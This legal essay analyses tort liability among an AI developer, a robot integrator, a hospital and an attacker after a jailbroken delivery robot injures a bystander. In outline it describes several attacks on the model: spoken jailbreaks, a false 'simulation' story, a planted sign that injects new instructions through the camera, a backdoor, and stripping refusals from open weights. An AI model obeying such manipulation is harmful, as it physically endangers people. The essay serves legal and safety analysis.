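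Sharkey would apply product liability and look at what the product did. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey argue that opacity is manageable because the standards for design defects depend on outcomes, so a court doesn't have to reconstruct how an AI system made its decisions. They would still vary the rules between different uses of AI. In her earlier essay, Sharkey proposes placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could most easily have prevented the harm, and expects lawsuits to force companies to reveal what they know about risks.

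This works well for the missing guard. An expert can run the visitor's words through the robot's planner a hundred times in simulation, with and without a guard, and count the collisions without examining the model's internals. This approach works less well for the developer's conduct outside the design, because the model may have no defect even if employees carelessly ignore alerts about suspicious use. Ramakrishnan notes that how much review employees should do depends on how good the automatic flagging is. The bystander can add a negligence claim, but a jury that has found the design sound may be reluctant to find the company careless. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find that a vehicle was negligently designed if the design wasn't defective.

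A second answer, the tort-warranty account, defines a defect as a malfunction. It treats strict liability as a kind of promise, enforceable without a contract, that a product will perform as safely as consumers expect. Jotwell's review of an earlier article by Geistfeld describes a related distinction between malfunctions, where consumers have clear and settled expectations, and disputes over design. The case for strict liability is stronger for malfunctions because a buyer can't tell which car is defective.

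The tort-warranty account is partly a response to the Restatement (Third), which defines a malfunction as a departure from what the maker intended. That definition suits an airbag, which should inflate when its sensors detect certain conditions. It gives odd results for a guard whose goal is "do not hit people", because every collision departs from that goal. The 95% guard would cut one integrator's injuries from two a year to one every ten years, but the remaining injury would still count as a malfunction, however carefully the integrator had built the guard. Under the tort-warranty account, the guard malfunctions only if it is more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning about its limits. An integrator that warned the hospital that the guard misses one attack in 20 would not be strictly liable just because one got through.

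This removes a penalty on building safeguards, but it is hard to apply to bystanders. The integrator warned the hospital that one attack in 20 would get past the guard, but the person in the corridor never heard that warning. If the hospital's expectations decide the case, the integrator can reduce its liability by claiming less for its guard, whereas using the bystander's expectations would require a guard that is close to perfect. The account also does little about a robot sold with a frank warning and no guard, so a bystander hurt by one would still need the risk-utility test.

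Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule within negligence law. A plaintiff who showed that the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could go to the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could then find for the plaintiff but wouldn't have to. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care. Both versions are based on *res ipsa loquitur*, an old rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that doesn't normally happen without it.

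One reason for the rule is the shortage of independent experts. Ramakrishnan observes that many people who understand these models have worked for the leading developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access. Because the rule is part of negligence law, it would also cover models that a developer gives away, and it would protect bystanders as much as customers. The rule would not establish that the model caused the injury, and a developer with good records could still persuade the jury that it had been careful.

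These ideas may eventually merge, because Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are both listed as participants in the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The project began in 2024 to draw principles from existing tort law.

### Whether a model that obeys an attacker has malfunctioned

The developer will say that the model did what it was designed to do, which was to take a user's instruction and plan how to carry it out, much as a car goes where its driver steers. The bystander will say that the developer also trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and that this training failed. Both descriptions are accurate, so the result depends on how the court defines a malfunction.

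Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction. Under one, a model malfunctions if it acts much like a human agent and does something that would be a serious and injurious legal wrong if a human did it. A porter who deliberately rammed someone with a cart on a stranger's orders would be committing battery, so a model that obeyed a plain request to hit the bystander seems to qualify. The case is weaker if the visitor persuaded the model that the corridor was a simulation and the person in it a test dummy, because a porter who sincerely believed that would not have intended to hurt anyone. A crude jailbreak is therefore better evidence of a malfunction, on this definition, than a clever one. Ramakrishnan accepts something similar when a user tricks a model into giving instructions for a chemical weapon. The model may have been as careful as a reasonable person, although its developer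 could still be liable for failing to monitor how people used it.

Under the other definition, a model malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation held by its user or by third parties. The bystander's argument is simpler here, because almost everyone walking through a hospital expects a robot not to hit them, even if someone tells it to. The developer can object that people expect this of the robot and have no particular view about the model inside it. That objection is fairly strong in the base case but much weaker in variant B, where the developer sold the model specifically for directing robots.

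The bystander has an easier case in variant D. The user asked for an ordinary delivery, and the model abandoned it because of a sign on the wall, so the developer can no longer say that the model was just following the user's instructions. The case is easier still in variant E, because neither the developer nor any honest user wanted the model to contain a backdoor.

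## Deciding whether deliberate misuse relieves the makers of liability

Even if the bystander proves that the robot or its model had a design defect, the integrator and the developer will argue that the visitor should pay, because the visitor deliberately used the robot to hurt someone. The visitor is certainly liable for battery. But few visitors have $2 million, and some will leave the building before anyone learns their names. Whether the bystander gets paid therefore depends on whether the visitor's act excuses the companies.

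### Duty, foreseeability and superseding cause

Lawyers often conflate three questions about misuse. The first is whether the maker had any duty to guard against it. The second is whether the misuse was foreseeable, meaning that the maker did not intend it but should have anticipated it and designed for it. The third is whether the attacker's act was a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability for the harm that follows.

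A company can foresee misuse and still avoid liability because it owed the victim no duty of care. Gun makers can easily foresee shootings, yet New York's highest court held in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) that they owed victims no such duty in how they marketed and distributed guns. A judge rules on duty, often before the companies have handed over any logs, while a jury usually decides foreseeability and causation if reasonable people could disagree about them.

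Under section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts volume on physical and emotional harm, conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's improper conduct. When another person's independent act also helped cause the harm, section 34 limits a careless party's liability to harm that results from the risks that made its conduct wrongful.

Suppose the integrator's failure to include a guard was careless because a visitor might talk the robot into hitting someone. If a visitor does so, the harm results from the risk that made the omission careless, so section 34 does not relieve the integrator of liability. The result could differ if the integrator's only fault was storing the robot's video without encryption, and the visitor used stolen video to learn when the bystander would be in the corridor. Encryption protects privacy, and a collision is a different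 kind of harm. Under section 34, whether a later act is a superseding cause depends largely on why the earlier conduct was wrongful, although many courts still ask separately how extraordinary the later act was.

Under the official comments in the Restatement's product liability volume, makers are responsible for designing against uses they should reasonably expect, but not against every conceivable abuse. Some misuse or alteration is so unreasonable, unusual and costly to avoid that a maker need not design against it. The cost of prevention therefore matters, so the $150 price of a guard helps the bystander's case here as well as in the risk-utility test.

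### The fertiliser bomb

On February 26, 1993, terrorists set off a bomb under the World Trade Center, killing six people. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the buildings, sued companies that allegedly made the ammonium nitrate and urea in the bomb.

In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a design claim that looked strong, even though it assumed that all the allegations were true. The Port Authority alleged that a process patented in 1968 could make ammonium nitrate fertiliser non-detonable by adding 5% to 10% of another fertiliser, at a nominal extra cost, and that any manufacturer could use the process for free from 1985. It also cited earlier bombings and European restrictions on such fertilisers.

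The judges found no duty under either New Jersey or New York law. The fertiliser was not explosive until the terrorists mixed it with other substances, and its purpose had nothing to do with bombing. The bombing was also not "objectively foreseeable", which in New Jersey depends on what a reasonable maker would expect from the industry's general experience. The judges considered such an event only a remote possibility, given one accidental explosion 50 years earlier, one American bombing almost 30 years earlier and scattered attacks abroad. They also held that the terrorists' act was a superseding cause.

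Duty probably decided the outcome. At a hearing, the trial judge had said he couldn't believe a jury would deny recovery on these facts. The Third Circuit explained that he was only predicting what a jury would do, not saying the law allowed recovery.

The opinion also relied on *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), which may be the most useful precedent for a robot company sued in New York. Someone had put cyanide in Tylenol capsules and returned them to a shop, and a customer died. The court held that manufacturers had no duty to design products to thwart criminal tampering, even though someone had poisoned Tylenol in the same way four years earlier.

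### The cockpit doors

On September 11, 2001, hijackers crashed one Boeing 757 into the Pentagon and another into a field near Shanksville, Pennsylvania. Relatives of people who died, and some of those injured at the Pentagon, sued Boeing, alleging that its poorly designed cockpit doors had let the hijackers in. Boeing argued, much as the fertiliser makers had, that it owed no duty to prevent the use of an aircraft as a weapon and that the hijackers' crimes broke the chain of causation.

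Alvin Hellerstein, a federal judge in New York, let most of the claims continue in *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003). The strict liability claims over the Pentagon crash failed, but only because Virginia doesn't recognise strict product liability. Although nobody had previously combined a hijacking with a suicide attack in this way, Hellerstein required only that Boeing could have foreseen an intruder in the cockpit causing a crash, not the exact plot. He called such a crash "the very risk that Boeing should reasonably have foreseen."

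Boeing also argued that the hijackers weren't the intended users of the doors. Hellerstein replied that the intended user of a locked door is the person who wants it to stay shut. Otherwise, he wrote, "no manufacturer of a door and lock system could ever be liable."

Hellerstein distinguished *Arcadian* on the ground that the fertiliser makers could not reasonably have foreseen terrorists turning their products into bombs. This distinction is not fully convincing, because people had made bombs from fertiliser before 1993, whereas nobody had flown a hijacked airliner into the Pentagon before 2001. The two courts described the events at different levels of detail. The Third Circuit considered whether fertiliser makers should have expected something like the World Trade Center bombing, while Hellerstein considered whether a weak cockpit door could lead to a crash. Lawyers in a robot case will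 argue over the same choice, because the harm will sound less foreseeable if the court asks about a visitor using an elaborate story to turn a delivery robot into a weapon than if it asks about someone talking the robot into doing something dangerous.

Hellerstein's ruling only allowed the claims to go forward and did not find the doors defective. But surviving a motion to dismiss would help the bystander, who needs the companies' records to prove much of the case.

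### Whether the robot is more like the fertiliser or the door

| Feature | Fertiliser | Cockpit door | Hospital robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the wrongdoer did | Mixed the product with other chemicals | Allegedly got through the door as Boeing had designed it | Spoke to the robot as the integrator had sold it |
| Danger before the wrongdoer acted | Not explosive by itself | An aircraft in flight can crash | A loaded cart moving among people can injure them |
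| Connection between the misuse and the product's purpose | Bombing has nothing to do with growing crops | A locked door is meant to keep intruders out | Driving along corridors is the robot's job |
| Maker's control at the time of the attack | None | Little | The developer's servers process the request; the integrator designed the system that accepts it |

The finished robot is much more like the door, because the visitor added nothing to it and gave it instructions through the microphone that the integrator had supplied for that purpose. *Elsroth* can be distinguished because the Tylenol killer replaced the contents of a capsule. An integrator that fitted a weak guard would find it especially hard to argue that attackers weren't its intended users, since a guard is meant to stop dangerous plans.

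The developer has a better argument in the base case. Like fertiliser, a general model has many useful purposes, and the developer may not know which customers are building robots. The developer could also cite *Jeld-Wen v. Gamble* (1998), a Virginia case that Hellerstein discussed. A child lightly touched a window screen with a defective latch, the screen came out, and the child fell through the window. The screen's maker wasn't liable because a screen is not meant to hold a child's weight. The developer could say that refusal training was likewise never meant to stop a loaded cart, and that the integrator should have fitted a safeguard designed to stop it.

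That argument depends on what the developer told its customers. If it advertised the model's refusals as protection against dangerous instructions, they begin to resemble a door. The comparison with the screen is very weak in variant B, because the developer sold the model for use in robots and helped build this one.

*Arcadian* fits best when the attacker has changed the model. Suppose someone downloads open weights, trains away the refusals, puts the result in a home-made robot and uses it to attack a neighbour. The original developer had no control over the alteration, and the altered version caused the danger. In variant A, by contrast, the integrator made the changes for an ordinary commercial product and the visitor altered nothing.

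Variant C raises a narrower point about alteration. *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), which the Third Circuit also cited, protected a New York manufacturer after a buyer removed a machine's safety guard, even if the removal was foreseeable. New Jersey courts have sometimes held makers responsible for foreseeable alterations. If the hospital disabled the integrator's guard, the integrator would therefore prefer New York law. Its case would be weaker if it had supplied a convenient off switch, because the bystander could argue that using the switch doesn't alter the product.

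### What makes manipulation foreseeable

Published attacks are probably the best evidence that the misuse was foreseeable, and researchers have been publishing attacks on commercial robots since 2024. The companies will answer that these were demonstrations and that nobody appears to have injured a member of the public this way. But an attack can happen without precedent, as it did when hijackers flew an airliner into the Pentagon in 2001.

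The legal effect of a developer's own safety testing varies by state. In New Jersey, *Indian Brand Farms Inc v. Novartis Crop Protection Inc* repeats the rule from *Arcadian* that a maker's knowledge of earlier misuse shows only "subjective foreseeability", which is irrelevant to the objective test. An internal report of 200 successful jailbreaks would therefore not settle whether the misuse was foreseeable. Under the same rule, a developer that did no testing can't rely on its ignorance if the rest of the industry knew of the danger. In a negligence claim elsewhere, the same report could be strong evidence that the developer knew of a risk and failed to act.

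The easier an attack is, the more a company should expect it. If a teenager can make the robot charge at someone by asking twice, the integrator should have anticipated that someone would try. An attack that takes a specialist months looks more extraordinary until someone publishes a tool that automates it. RoboPAIR is already automated, so the next person to use it may be less skilled than its inventors.

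Misuse isn't foreseeable just because it's easy. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Patterson* (1963), a six-year-old boy threw a railway switch under a stopped train, and several cars derailed when the train moved off. Virginia's highest court held that the railroad couldn't reasonably have foreseen this, even though a small child had managed it. Nobody had tampered with that switch in 40 years, and preventing it would have meant posting employees at or near every switch, a much greater burden than fitting a guard to a robot.

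Earlier incidents could leave the developer in a worse position than the integrator. If reports from all 50 fleets reach the developer, it could recognise a pattern within a month, when most integrators would still have seen no injuries. The developer would then struggle to argue that the next attack was unforeseeable.

Jurors may care less about these distinctions than judges do. Jorge Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. If so, the companies have a strong incentive to persuade a judge before trial that they owed no duty of care.

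### Car-hacking suits without an injury

In *Cahen v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2017), drivers who had not been hurt sued because, they said, poor security left their cars open to hacking and they had paid too much for them. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal because the drivers lacked standing, which in federal court requires a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. The drivers knew of no car that anyone had hacked outside a controlled setting.

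The overpayment claim failed too, because the plaintiffs had no facts showing that their cars were worth less. Nearly all cars on the market had wireless technology that might be vulnerable. A hospital that wanted its money back because its robots could be jailbroken would face a similar difficulty, since competing robots might all have the same weakness.

*Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022) arose from a 2015 demonstration in which researchers working with *Wired* magazine hacked a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it. FCA, formerly Chrysler, issued a recall and a free software update. Four people then sued FCA and Harman, which had designed the vulnerable entertainment system, on behalf of everyone who had bought or leased an affected vehicle. No other vehicle had been hacked. Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Class Claims Based Upon Speculative Hacking Risk* (2022)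 explains that even after the parties had exchanged evidence, the plaintiffs offered none showing that the weakness had harmed them.

These rulings don't protect a company once someone is hurt. Goldman, in *Hackers Could Take Control Of Your Car*, observed that buyers couldn't sue over hackable software "until there's some tragedy". The bystander has been injured and so has standing. The demonstrations that were too speculative to support the drivers' claims would also help the bystander, because they made the danger known to manufacturers.

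The Ninth Circuit also noted that the *Cahen* plaintiffs had not described a risk so immediate that they had to stop using their cars and pay for alternatives. A hospital that withdrew its robots after a published attack and hired porters to replace them could describe such a risk. The hospital might also have a contract claim against the integrator, and not all state courts apply the federal standing rule.

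### Whether a ban in the terms of use helps

The developer's terms probably forbid jailbreaking and may forbid using the model to hurt anyone. These terms give the developer little protection against a claim by the bystander, who never agreed to them. Under section 18 of the Restatement's product liability volume, contractual disclaimers don't defeat an otherwise valid claim for personal injury from a new product. The visitor may never have seen the terms either, since the developer's contract is with the integrator.

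Banning a misuse in writing can even hurt the developer, because it is then hard to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. A ban is also a poor substitute for a safer design. For example, a sign forbidding hijackers from entering the cockpit would have done little to protect Boeing from liability.

A ban in the terms of use helps a developer's defence more if the developer enforces it. A developer that looks for jailbreaks, warns integrators about them and suspends careless customers can present the ban as part of its reasonable care. If it only posts the terms on its website and ignores its own alerts, the ban mostly becomes evidence against it.

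A ban on connecting the model to robots at all is more promising. Suppose the integrator agreed to the ban and then disguised the robot's navigation commands as ordinary office software. The developer could argue quite persuasively that it had no reason to expect the model to move a cart. It could not argue this if its servers had spent a year receiving requests that openly listed a navigation tool. Even an ineffective ban may help the developer recover money from the integrator under their contract, but that doesn't reduce what the bystander can claim.

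### How far the duty should reach

Courts have long hesitated to make sellers of ordinary goods screen their buyers. The official commentary to section 19, which Ramakrishnan quotes, gives the example of car dealers, who have no duty to check whether customers hold valid driving licences. Dealers can foresee that some buyers will drive badly, but selling cars is normal and useful, so judges consider the policy consequences before letting claims against the seller reach a jury.

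The reluctance has practical reasons. In *Hamilton*, distributors, retailers and illegal owners stood between a gun maker and a victim, and the court doubted that a duty would do enough good to justify the burden. New York judges also worry about limitless liability and the unfairness of making one person pay for another's wrongdoing. The developer can argue that it supplies a model for thousands of lawful purposes and can't investigate everyone who might speak to a machine that uses it.

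*Hamilton* also contains the best answer to that argument. The court was more willing to impose a duty where a defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim put the defendant in the best position to prevent the harm. Hellerstein relied on this when he held that airlines and their security companies, which controlled who and what got onto the planes, owed a duty to people on the ground. A developer that hosts its model has a comparable checkpoint because every request passes through its servers, while a gun maker has none once the gun has left the factory.

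A large number of possible victims does not necessarily rule out the duty. Hellerstein reasoned that even a large group is limited if only people with physical injuries or damaged property can sue. A hundred injured bystanders a year would be a limited group in that sense, unlike everyone who felt less safe in a hospital.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability for all misuse would reach too far, but that the position that a developer should never be liable for foreseeably enabling misuse is "doctrinally and normatively indefensible." Ramakrishnan doesn't work out where liability should end, but suggests that judges may need to limit or tailor the duty in many contexts, and argues that negligence law is flexible enough to let them.

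For physical robots, a duty that depends on control and knowledge seems more defensible than either extreme. It would require a developer that hosts its model to maintain reasonable refusals and respond to signs of attacks on robots, but not to vet every hospital visitor. The integrator would owe more, because it chose who could command the machine. A developer that released its weights years ago would owe less after release, though it could still have been careless in preparing them.

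Later rulings from the September 11 litigation suggest a further limit on liability. Claims Journal (2012) reports that Hellerstein found United Airlines owed no duty to the company leasing 7 World Trade Center, which collapsed after another airline's hijacked plane hit a neighbouring tower. The hijackers had passed through that airline's screening. If the visitor had asked an unrelated company's chatbot to write the jailbreak, that company might bear some responsibility for its model's answer. But it would have had no control over the robot or the model directing it, so the bystander's claim against it would be much weaker.

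### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). A company therefore can't avoid blaming either the visitor or itself by saying that the AI made its own decision. The definition of AI includes systems whose outputs can influence physical environments, so it covers a robot's planner. The wording also seems to cover the developer, the integrator and the hospital.

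The law does not make any of them automatically liable. The bystander must still prove a defect or carelessness, and the defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. Amendments on the Senate floor in September 2025 were meant to clarify this, according to the California Legislature (2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

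AB 316 therefore changes little in the base case, because the companies can still make their main argument, that a human attacker caused the collision. The law matters more when there was no attacker, or when the companies can't prove there was one.

The law also leaves open a question about foreseeability. Suppose the visitor asked the robot to hurry, and the model responded by making it ram someone. The developer might argue that nobody could have predicted such a strange reaction. The law allows evidence about foreseeability, but this argument comes close to claiming that the model acted on its own, a defense the law forbids. California courts will have to decide when a foreseeability argument amounts to that forbidden defense.

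### An injured bystander, an injured attacker and a planted sign

The bystander in the base case should usually overcome the integrator's misuse defence. Attacks on robots were public knowledge, preventing them was fairly cheap, and the visitor did what a safeguard is supposed to prevent. The bystander's claim against the developer is less certain to succeed, especially in a state whose judges read *Arcadian* and *Elsroth* broadly.

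The bystander can strengthen the claim by describing the failure without mentioning manipulation. In the September 11 litigation, the owners and operators of the World Trade Center said they had no duty to guard against unprecedented crimes. Judge Hellerstein held that they still had a duty to take reasonable fire precautions, even when criminals started the fire. A hospital robot should likewise slow down near people whether a jailbreak, a software error or a nurse's mistake sent it towards them. If the lack of a speed limit made the robot defective, proving that the visitor's words were unusual does little to help the companies.

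If the robot instead turned too sharply and crushed the visitor's own foot, a court would have much less sympathy for the visitor, even though the design is the same. The Third Circuit has quoted a New Jersey court's remark that someone who uses a power saw as a nail clipper can't complain about the result. Some states refuse to compensate people for injuries suffered while committing a serious crime. Others would reduce the award according to the visitor's share of the fault.

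But the visitor's purpose matters. A 12-year-old who tells the robot to play chase also makes it do something its operator doesn't want, but it is easy to foresee that children will play with a talking machine. That child would have a far better claim than an adult trying to break someone's leg.

In variant D, the porter asked for a normal delivery and misused nothing. The companies can still argue that whoever planted the sign was a superseding cause, and the case of the boy at the railway switch is probably their closest precedent. But the railroad would have needed people to watch its switches, while the integrator can stop text in camera images from changing the robot's task without watching the hospital's walls. Researchers had also publicised attacks using signs.

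The bystander could also cite the Tallinn accident, which Starship blamed partly on an illuminated advertisement. If a robot has to cope with objects that mislead it by accident, its maker can't easily say that it had no reason to prepare for one placed on purpose. The developer's best response in variant D would be that it had provided a separate channel for observations, which the integrator ignored.

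## Dividing the damages among the developer, integrator, operator and attacker

If the visitor's attack doesn't relieve the others of liability, the bystander can hold several parties liable for one $2 million injury. The visitor, who is probably the most to blame, is probably also the least able to pay, so the amount the bystander collects depends on how the jury divides the fault and whether state law makes the other parties cover the visitor's share. The other parties include the hospital, which decided where the robot went and who could get near it but didn't design or sell it.

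### What the hospital and its staff can be at fault for

Strict product liability applies to sellers, so the bystander would normally have to prove that the hospital was negligent. For example, the hospital may have switched off the guard, ignored updates, let strangers give the robot spoken orders, or sent it unsupervised down crowded corridors.

An operator isn't always negligent when it delays an update or leaves a robot's speech interface open. A hospital that delays an update for two days to test it has probably acted sensibly, but one that spends six months ignoring an update marked as a fix for a known jailbreak probably hasn't. An open speech interface counts against the hospital if the integrator supplied a staff-only setting that nobody turned on. If the robot had no such setting, the fault is mostly the integrator's.

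The hospital may not be able to defend itself by saying that no visitor had ever attacked anyone through a robot there. In *Nash v Port Auth. of N.Y. & N.J.*, a New York appeals judge, Lippman (2008), rejected a similar defence from the owner of the World Trade Center after the 1993 bombing. Lippman wrote that the law requires "notice, not history", so an owner can have a duty to prevent a crime that has never happened on its property. A hospital that had read the integrator's bulletin about jailbreaks would have notice. Lippman also rejected the argument that the owner should be excused because the attackers might have managed a similar attack some other way. On that reasoning, the hospital couldn't excuse itself by arguing that the visitor could have pushed a cart into someone by hand. A higher court later reversed the result, but on a ground that protects only public bodies.

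Georgia law favors property owners much more. A 2025 law limits their liability for a third party's wrongdoing, for instance by requiring knowledge of earlier wrongdoing on the property or within 500 yards of it, according to Jones Day's *Georgia Enacts Major Tort Reform Legislation* (2025). Knowing about a jailbreak that researchers published in another state might not meet that requirement. It is also unclear whether Georgia's courts would apply a law about property security to a manipulated robot.

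The hospital is liable for its staff as well as for its own decisions. An employer ordinarily pays for injuries its employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer wasn't negligent, as Open Casebook's *Liability and Responsibility* explains. If a porter carelessly tells the robot to hurry through a crowd, an injured bystander can claim from the hospital without showing that it trained the porter badly.

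Liability is harder to allocate when staff cause harm deliberately. Lewis Brisbois' *Applications of Joint & Several Liability in CA Personal Injury Lawsuits* gives the example of a bouncer who hits a customer. The customer can argue that the bouncer was acting within the job, or that the bar knew or should have known he was unfit and supervised him negligently. Because using force is part of a bouncer's job but not a porter's, a court might decide that a porter who used the robot to ram a colleague's visitor was acting outside the job, leaving only the negligent supervision claim.

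Juries sometimes assign separate shares of the fault to an employee and an employer. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), in which the jury put 19% on the employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% took the employer past the 60% mark at which Pennsylvania can make one defendant pay the whole award.

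### When the injured person works at the hospital

If the cart had hit a nurse on duty, workers' compensation would usually bar the nurse from suing the hospital. The hospital's insurance would cover medical costs and part of the lost wages, but not pain and suffering.

That bar protects only the employer, so the nurse could still sue the integrator and the developer. Peter Hinterdobler, for example, sued both Tesla and Fanuc over an industrial robot that Fanuc made. If a suit against a maker succeeds, the compensation insurer can usually recover from the award what it has paid.

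Many states make an exception if the employer meant to injure the employee. Ohio law presumes that intent when an employer deliberately removes an "equipment safety guard" and an injury results, but the employer can rebut the presumption. A nurse hurt in variant C could argue that a software guard counts, though the legislators presumably had physical guards in mind.

### When the hospital switches off the guard

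In variant C the hospital had switched off the guard, so its share of the damages should rise. How much depends on who switched it off and why. A manager who disabled the guard on every robot to speed up deliveries deliberately accepted the risk, while a nurse who turned it off during an emergency and forgot to turn it back on made an ordinary mistake. The hospital is liable for either, but a jury would probably treat them differently.

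The integrator could still be partly liable if the guard stopped the robot for no reason several times a day and anyone could disable it with one tap. Disabling the guard hardly changes the developer's liability, because the model was just as easy to jailbreak with it on.

A Florida case shows how small a manufacturer's share of damages can be after someone removes a safeguard. In March 2018, Barrett Riley's parents had Tesla limit their car to 85 mph. Riley had the limiter removed a few weeks later, and he and a passenger died in a crash that May. WLRN (2025) reports that the jury found Tesla negligent over the limiter and set damages at $10.5 million, but assigned Tesla only 1% of the fault. Tesla therefore owed $105,000, and a federal appeals court upheld the result. The integrator in variant C has a better argument for a small share than Tesla did, in that it removed nothing, whereas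 Tesla's own mechanics removed the limiter. But Riley had asked for the change and was driving, while the hospital's bystander had no say in either the guard or the robot.

### Three ways to divide $2 million

Under comparative fault, the jury divides 100% of the fault among the responsible parties, who can include the injured person. The bystander in the running case did nothing wrong, but one who walked into the robot's path while reading a phone might get 10%, which would cut the award from $2 million to $1.8 million. Some states bar recovery for anyone whose share reaches about half, and a few bar it for anyone even slightly at fault.

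Suppose the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the attacker, 25% to the integrator, 15% to the hospital as operator and 10% to the developer, and the attacker has no money. States use three main rules to divide the damages, sometimes in combination.

- **Several liability:** each party pays only its own share, so the bystander loses whatever the attacker can't pay.
- **Reallocation:** the court spreads the attacker's unpaid share over the others in proportion to their own shares.
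- **Joint and several liability:** the bystander can collect the whole award from any one liable party.

| Party | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under reallocation | Most the bystander can demand under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 50% | $0 of the $1 million owed | $0 | $2 million, but cannot pay |
| Integrator | 25% | $500,000 | $1 million | $2 million |
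| Operator (the hospital) | 15% | $300,000 | $600,000 | $2 million |
| Developer | 10% | $200,000 | $400,000 | $2 million |
| **Bystander collects in total** | | **$1 million** | **$2 million** | **$2 million** |

The reallocation figures leave out the attacker and scale up the other parties' shares in proportion. The three solvent parties' shares total 50%, so the integrator's 25% becomes 50% of the award, the hospital's 15% becomes 30% and the developer's 10% becomes 20%. Nguyen and colleagues found that American courts and statutes usually divide an unpaid share proportionally rather than equally. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California appeals court raised shares of 10% and 40% to 20% and 80% after a third party proved insolvent.

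Joint and several liability determines whom the bystander can collect from, but not who finally bears the loss. A developer that paid the whole $2 million could seek contribution, meaning repayment of the other parties' shares. If the integrator and the hospital could both pay, the three would usually end up paying the same amounts as under reallocation. The companies, rather than the bystander, carry the risk that one of them can't pay. If the hospital had gone bankrupt too, the integrator and the developer would split the $2 million in the ratio 25 to 10, or about $1.43 million and $571,000.

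New York mixes the rules. A defendant with 50% or less of the fault owes only its own share of noneconomic losses, such as pain and suffering, but can still owe all of the economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages. Suppose the award is $800,000 for economic losses and $1.2 million for noneconomic losses. The bystander could collect the full $800,000 from any of the three, plus half of the $1.2 million from all of them together, for a total of $1.4 million. If the jury had assigned the hospital 51% of the fault, the bystander could have collected the full $2 million from it.

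The exact division of fault can also matter little to the bystander. In variant C, a jury might keep the attacker at 50%, raise the hospital to 30%, and cut the integrator to 12% and the developer to 8%. Under several liability, the hospital would then owe twice as much, $600,000, but the bystander would still get $1 million because the attacker's half goes unpaid under either split. The three defendants would fight hard over those percentages, but the bystander would have little reason to care unless one of them crossed a threshold or couldn't pay.

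An injured nurse could recover less than the bystander. If the jury still assigns 15% of the fault to the hospital, which the nurse can't sue, the nurse would collect only $700,000 from the two makers under several liability, plus workers' compensation. Some states reduce this shortfall. Nguyen and colleagues note that Utah scales up the other parties' shares when the immune parties' share is under 40%. The two makers would then owe a total of about $824,000.

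### Comparing carelessness with a deliberate attack

Under several liability, the attacker's 50% share costs the bystander $1 million. Some states avoid this result by not letting juries compare intentional wrongdoing with negligence. Bublick (2008), in *Upside Down?*, reported that only a minority of states allowed this comparison. In most of the others, a negligent party that had failed to prevent a crime owed the victim full compensation. Connecticut's Supreme Court allowed the comparison in 1998, but the legislature promptly overruled it.

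Fairness is the main argument for comparing the attacker's fault with that of the negligent parties. A developer with 10% of the fault can reasonably object to paying for harm that someone else caused intentionally. Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, made a similar point about businesses when he proposed the state's 2025 law. Law360's *How Ga. Hopes To Leash Injury Suits And Litigation Funders* describes a $45 million verdict that helped prompt it. A gunman had shot James Carmichael in a CVS car park in Atlanta. The jury assigned 95% of the fault to the store, 5% to Carmichael and none to the gunman, who was never identified.

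Georgia now presumes that a division is unreasonable if the criminals' total share is smaller than the total share of those who were careless, according to *Comprehensive Tort Reform*, a summary by ATRA, an advocacy group that supports such laws. If the law applied to the running case, a 50–50 split between the attacker and the others would not trigger the presumption. If the attacker's share were 49%, the judge would have to order a new trial unless the bystander could justify the division.

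Bublick argues that it is a mistake to compare a careless party's fault with an attacker's. Both can behave very badly, but because fault is divided into percentages, raising one party's share lowers the other's. The more vicious the attack, the less the careless party pays, even though it should have guarded against exactly that kind of attack. A tiny share can have almost the same effect as a ruling that the party owed no duty. The problem is particularly acute for robots, because a visitor who manipulates one and leaves the building can still be assigned half the fault. Some states let juries assign a share to a criminal nobody has identified.

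Section 14 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability offers a compromise. A party that is liable because it failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong owes the attacker's share as well as its own. In the running case, the integrator could owe 75% of the award, or $1.5 million, the hospital 65% and the developer 60%, although the bystander could never collect more than $2 million in all. The bystander can recover the full award even if the rule covers only one defendant, provided the defendants are solvent. If it covers only the integrator, the integrator's $1.5 million, the hospital's $300,000 and the developer's $200,000 add up to the full $2 million.

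Section 14 fits a missing guard well, since a guard is meant largely to stop manipulated plans. It fits a missing speed limit badly, because a speed limit protects people mainly from ordinary collisions. If the bystander's lawyer describes the failure without mentioning the attack, it is easier to show that the attack didn't relieve the makers of liability, but the bystander could lose the benefit of section 14 and, in a state with several liability, half of the award. The lawyer would therefore probably plead both defects.

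### The World Trade Center verdict

The 1993 World Trade Center bombing led to the best-known American division of liability between a careless party and deliberate attackers. People and businesses harmed by the bomb sued the Port Authority, which lost its own suit against the fertiliser makers in *Arcadian*.

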